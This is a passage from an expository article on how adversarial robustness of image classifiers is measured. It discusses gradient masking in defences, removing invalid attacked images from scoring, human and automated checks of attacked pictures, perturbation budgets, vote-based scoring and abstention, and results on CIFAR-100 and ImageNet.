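Suppose a channel has a mean of 2.0 and $\alpha\sigma$ is 0.1. Every value from 1.9 to 2.1 becomes 2.0, so an attack that shifts a value from 2.02 to 2.08 has no effect. Amini and colleagues reason that the most common values carry the least information, so blocking small variations around them harms the network little but hampers the attacker. They tried a range of values for $\alpha$ and kept the one that gave the most robustness without hurting clean accuracy.

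The same step also has zero gradient inside the band, where a small change to the input leaves the output unchanged. Amini and colleagues point out that this would stall training, so they add the step afterwards. The zero gradient could also keep an attack such as PGD from pushing a value towards the edge of the band, even when crossing the edge would change the answer.

AutoAttack offers some protection because one of its attacks, Square Attack, uses no gradients. A stricter test would calculate the gradients as if the extra step weren't there, then try the resulting images on the full network. The gain is only 157 images, so a small number of missed adversarial images could account for it. VanillaBench lists AutoAttack accuracies, so its 75.28% would stay the same even if a different attack produced a lower figure. If the whole gain disappeared, the headroom for the first three floors in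 the table would return to 26.3, 19.0 and 16.8 points.

A newer add-on has a similar problem, which its inventor addresses directly. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaces only the final layer of a network. An ordinary final layer multiplies an image's features by weights for each class. Wang's replacement picks the class whose typical example is closest to the features, which makes the answer less sensitive to small changes in them. But part of each typical example comes from the original layer's predictions on the images being classified, so a tiny perturbation can abruptly change the comparison.

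Wang warns that gradient attacks do badly against such a design and that a naive evaluation would make it look more robust than it is. Wang proposes attacking several substitute networks, including the original without the add-on, and counting any picture that fools the full system. Wang reports that the add-on makes several of the most robust existing networks more robust. The result isn't on the leaderboard in VanillaBench, so it hasn't had the check that RobustBench's maintainers carry out on their entries.

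### Scoring without the invalid images

Bartoldson and colleagues propose to delete from the benchmark the images that AutoAttack can make invalid. With 727 images gone, the Livermore network's score becomes

$$\frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000-727}=79.49\%$$

Shortening the test raises the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. The team aimed to track robustness as a fraction of human performance, but this fraction hardly changes. The network reaches 81.5% of the human score on the full test and 82.4% on the shortened one, while the gap between them widens slightly, from 16.8 to 17.0 percentage points. The benchmark looks more solvable after the deletion because the human score is closer to 100%.

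The network's score rose only because all 727 deleted images were failures. Deleting any other 727 failures would also have given exactly 79.49%, while deleting 727 images at random from the whole test set would have left the score near 73.7%. The selection also raised the human score, because the validity rule kept the images that people had labelled correctly.

Applying the same list to a second network creates a bigger problem. Suppose this network also has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, but it correctly classifies 300 of the 727 deleted images. On the shortened test it gets 7,071 of 9,273 right, or 76.3%. It would score more than three points below the Livermore network, although the two were equal on the full test. Each network would need a list made from its own failures, but then the networks would be tested on different images.

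One could avoid this by keeping all 10,000 images in the test and reporting two numbers, the robust error and the part of it that falls on invalid pictures. For the Livermore network, these are 26.3% and 7.3%. The second number still depends on the attack, but it doesn't change the ranking, and readers can subtract it.

### Checking each network's failures

To report the invalid part, people would have to look at a sample of each network's failures. If a few people labelled a random 500 of the roughly 2,500 failures of a current network, their estimate of the invalid part would have a sampling error of about one percentage point of the test set.

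In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) provide a tested procedure for recruiting such people and an idea of how many to invite. They studied attacks that alter ImageNet photographs without a limit on pixel changes, for example by changing an object's colour, and asked online participants whether each picture looked modified. Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and show that they could spot an altered picture. Hidden checks then caught those who weren't paying attention. Of 599 people invited, 346 produced usable answers.

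Each participant rated 50 real and 50 attacked pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible only if they could show that the average ratings of real and attacked pictures differed by less than 0.2. None of the six attacks met this standard. Pictures altered by the least noticeable attack had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real pictures in the same experiment.

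A study with 50 participants costs about £215 and yields 5,000 ratings. If naming an object takes about as long as judging whether a picture looks modified, the same sum would buy ten labels for each of 500 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures.

The question would have to change, however, because a rating of how modified a picture looks doesn't establish which class it shows. One of the six attacks produced essentially new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals, yet people rated them as less obviously modified than the pictures from three of the other attacks.

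Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, rate the pictures, at a cost of up to $4.90 per attack. It correctly marked most of the pictures as modified for five of the attacks, but only 29% for the attack that people also found hardest to spot. A cheap model may therefore be least useful on the most convincing pictures.

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, tried to automate checking whether an altered picture still shows its class. They used an image generator to add snow, fog or a change of artistic style to pictures in increasing amounts, and sometimes the object disappeared. Their filter runs four tests. Two use CLIP, a model that measures how well images and texts match, to compare the altered picture with a written description of its class. The other two compare the altered picture's features with those of the original. The filter deletes a picture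 if at least two tests flag it.

On hand-labelled pictures, the filter removed 88% of those that had lost their class and 12% of the valid ones. A simpler filter that used only the text comparison removed 90% and 36%, respectively. The extra pictures it removed were mostly difficult, so a classifier tested on the rest looked more robust than it was.

The Livermore counts show how much such mistakes would matter. Suppose that both filters had the same error rates on the network's 2,629 failures.

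| How the 2,629 failures are checked | Invalid images removed | Valid images removed | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with the study's rule | 727 | 0 | 79.5% |
| Four-test filter | about 640 | about 228 | 80.7% |
| Text comparison only | about 654 | about 685 | 85.1% |

In the table, the people's decisions count as correct. Both filters could perform worse against real attacks. Dünkel and colleagues tested them on snow and style changes, not on perturbations chosen to fool a network, and the same picture might fool both the classifier and the models inside the filter.

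### Changing what the attacker may do

Lowering the perturbation budget would produce fewer invalid images. An attack that can change each pixel by at most 4 levels can change the contrast between a horse's muzzle and the grass by at most 8, so a muzzle that starts 12 levels brighter than the grass stays at least 4 levels brighter. The attacks need no redesign. To test this, researchers could attack one network with budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels and have people label the images it misclassifies at each budget.

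But a lower budget also makes the test easier for reasons unrelated to invalid images. The other standard CIFAR-10 test, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, allows changes of about 2.3 levels per value if the attacker spreads them evenly. The record robust accuracy on that test is 87.28%, so the robust error is half as large as at 8/255. Most of the difference could come from pictures that people would still recognize at 8/255, and a test with a lower budget would no longer expose those failures.

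One response to Tramèr and colleagues' objection to a single budget is to give each image its own budget, just below the smallest change that makes people see something else. Finding these budgets is expensive. Showing ten people each of the 10,000 test images at four levels of attack would take 400,000 answers and cost about £17,000 at the rate above. The budgets might also be too large, because an attack can miss changes that alter what people see, as the automated search on handwritten digits often did.

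A third option is to limit how different the attacked picture looks, using a computed measure of visual similarity instead of pixel values. Human ratings collected by Fazlija and colleagues suggest that existing measures aren't good enough. The team tested 15 measures that compare an altered picture with its original. Even the most consistent measure rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings (1 would be perfect agreement), and for three of the six attacks its correlation was close to zero. When the team combined eight automated quality scores, the attack that people noticed most easily scored best.

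Those ratings were about visible modification, so a measure that fails to match them could still predict changes of class. But it would have to do so even against an attacker who searches for its mistakes, and Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect measure is as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

### Changing what counts as a right answer

Another option is to keep the attack the same but score the network against people's votes on the attacked picture instead of the original label. If six people see a dog and four see a horse, "dog" would earn 0.6 of a point and "horse" 0.4. A simpler version gives full credit for the majority answer. Under that version, the Livermore network's answers on the 284 or so deceptive images would count as correct, because a majority of people agreed with them. Its accuracy would rise to at least 76.5%, assuming that the 7,371 images it already gets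 right still count as correct.

That assumption hides a flaw, because voters would see only pictures that changed the network's answer. A network that kept answering "horse" while the picture turned into a dog would still get full credit. To treat changed and unchanged answers alike, the attack would have to look for pictures on which the network and people disagree, which would require asking people during the search. Even showing voters only the pictures that changed the answer requires new votes for every network. Ten votes on each of 2,500 failures would cost about £1,100.

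Ambiguous images are the strongest reason to let a classifier abstain. Abstaining must carry a penalty, because otherwise a network that always abstained would score perfectly. If the penalty is one point for a wrong answer and half a point for abstaining, a network should abstain whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. If the Livermore network had abstained on only the roughly 443 ambiguous images, its average penalty would have fallen from 26.3% to about 24.1%.

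Abstaining reduces error only slightly, and a real network would probably achieve less. Robust networks have fairly low confidence even in images they classify correctly, so a confidence threshold that rejects ambiguous pictures could also reject many clear ones. Abstaining also helps little with a deceptive picture, because the network may not distinguish it from an ordinary picture of a dog. An attacker could also try to make the network abstain on a picture that people find easy, and penalizing that fairly would again require data on what people see.

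### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Robust error is higher on RobustBench's other two datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but fall into 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Amini and colleagues' method holds the record in all four tests VanillaBench lists, each time applied to an existing robust network.

| Test | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust error |
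|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 37.9% |

Much of the robust error on the larger label sets occurs even without an attack. On CIFAR-100, the record network gets 24.9% of the clean images wrong, while the best network without adversarial training gets 3.9% wrong. Wu and colleagues' transformer comes within a point of the record under attack (44.07%) and is 82.45% accurate on clean images, so a network can improve on clean images without losing much robustness. On ImageNet, errors on clean images account for 21.2 of the 37.9 points of robust error.

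These figures don't establish a floor comparable to the 7.3%. Bartoldson and colleagues left the effect of invalid images on other benchmarks for further study, and Fazlija and colleagues' ImageNet ratings don't record which class people saw. There is reason to expect a larger share of invalid images on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The images are just as small and the perturbation budget is the same, but many classes are closely related, such as oak and maple trees, so less has to change to turn one into the other.

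For ImageNet, the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues suggest a smaller share. Their targeted attacks began to have a clear effect on people at an ℓ2 length of about 9, and a perturbation of 4/255 on a 224-by-224 picture has a length of at most about 6.1. But their participants chose among nine broad classes such as "dog" and "bird". ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and an attack that leaves a picture recognizable as a dog could still make two breeds hard to tell apart.
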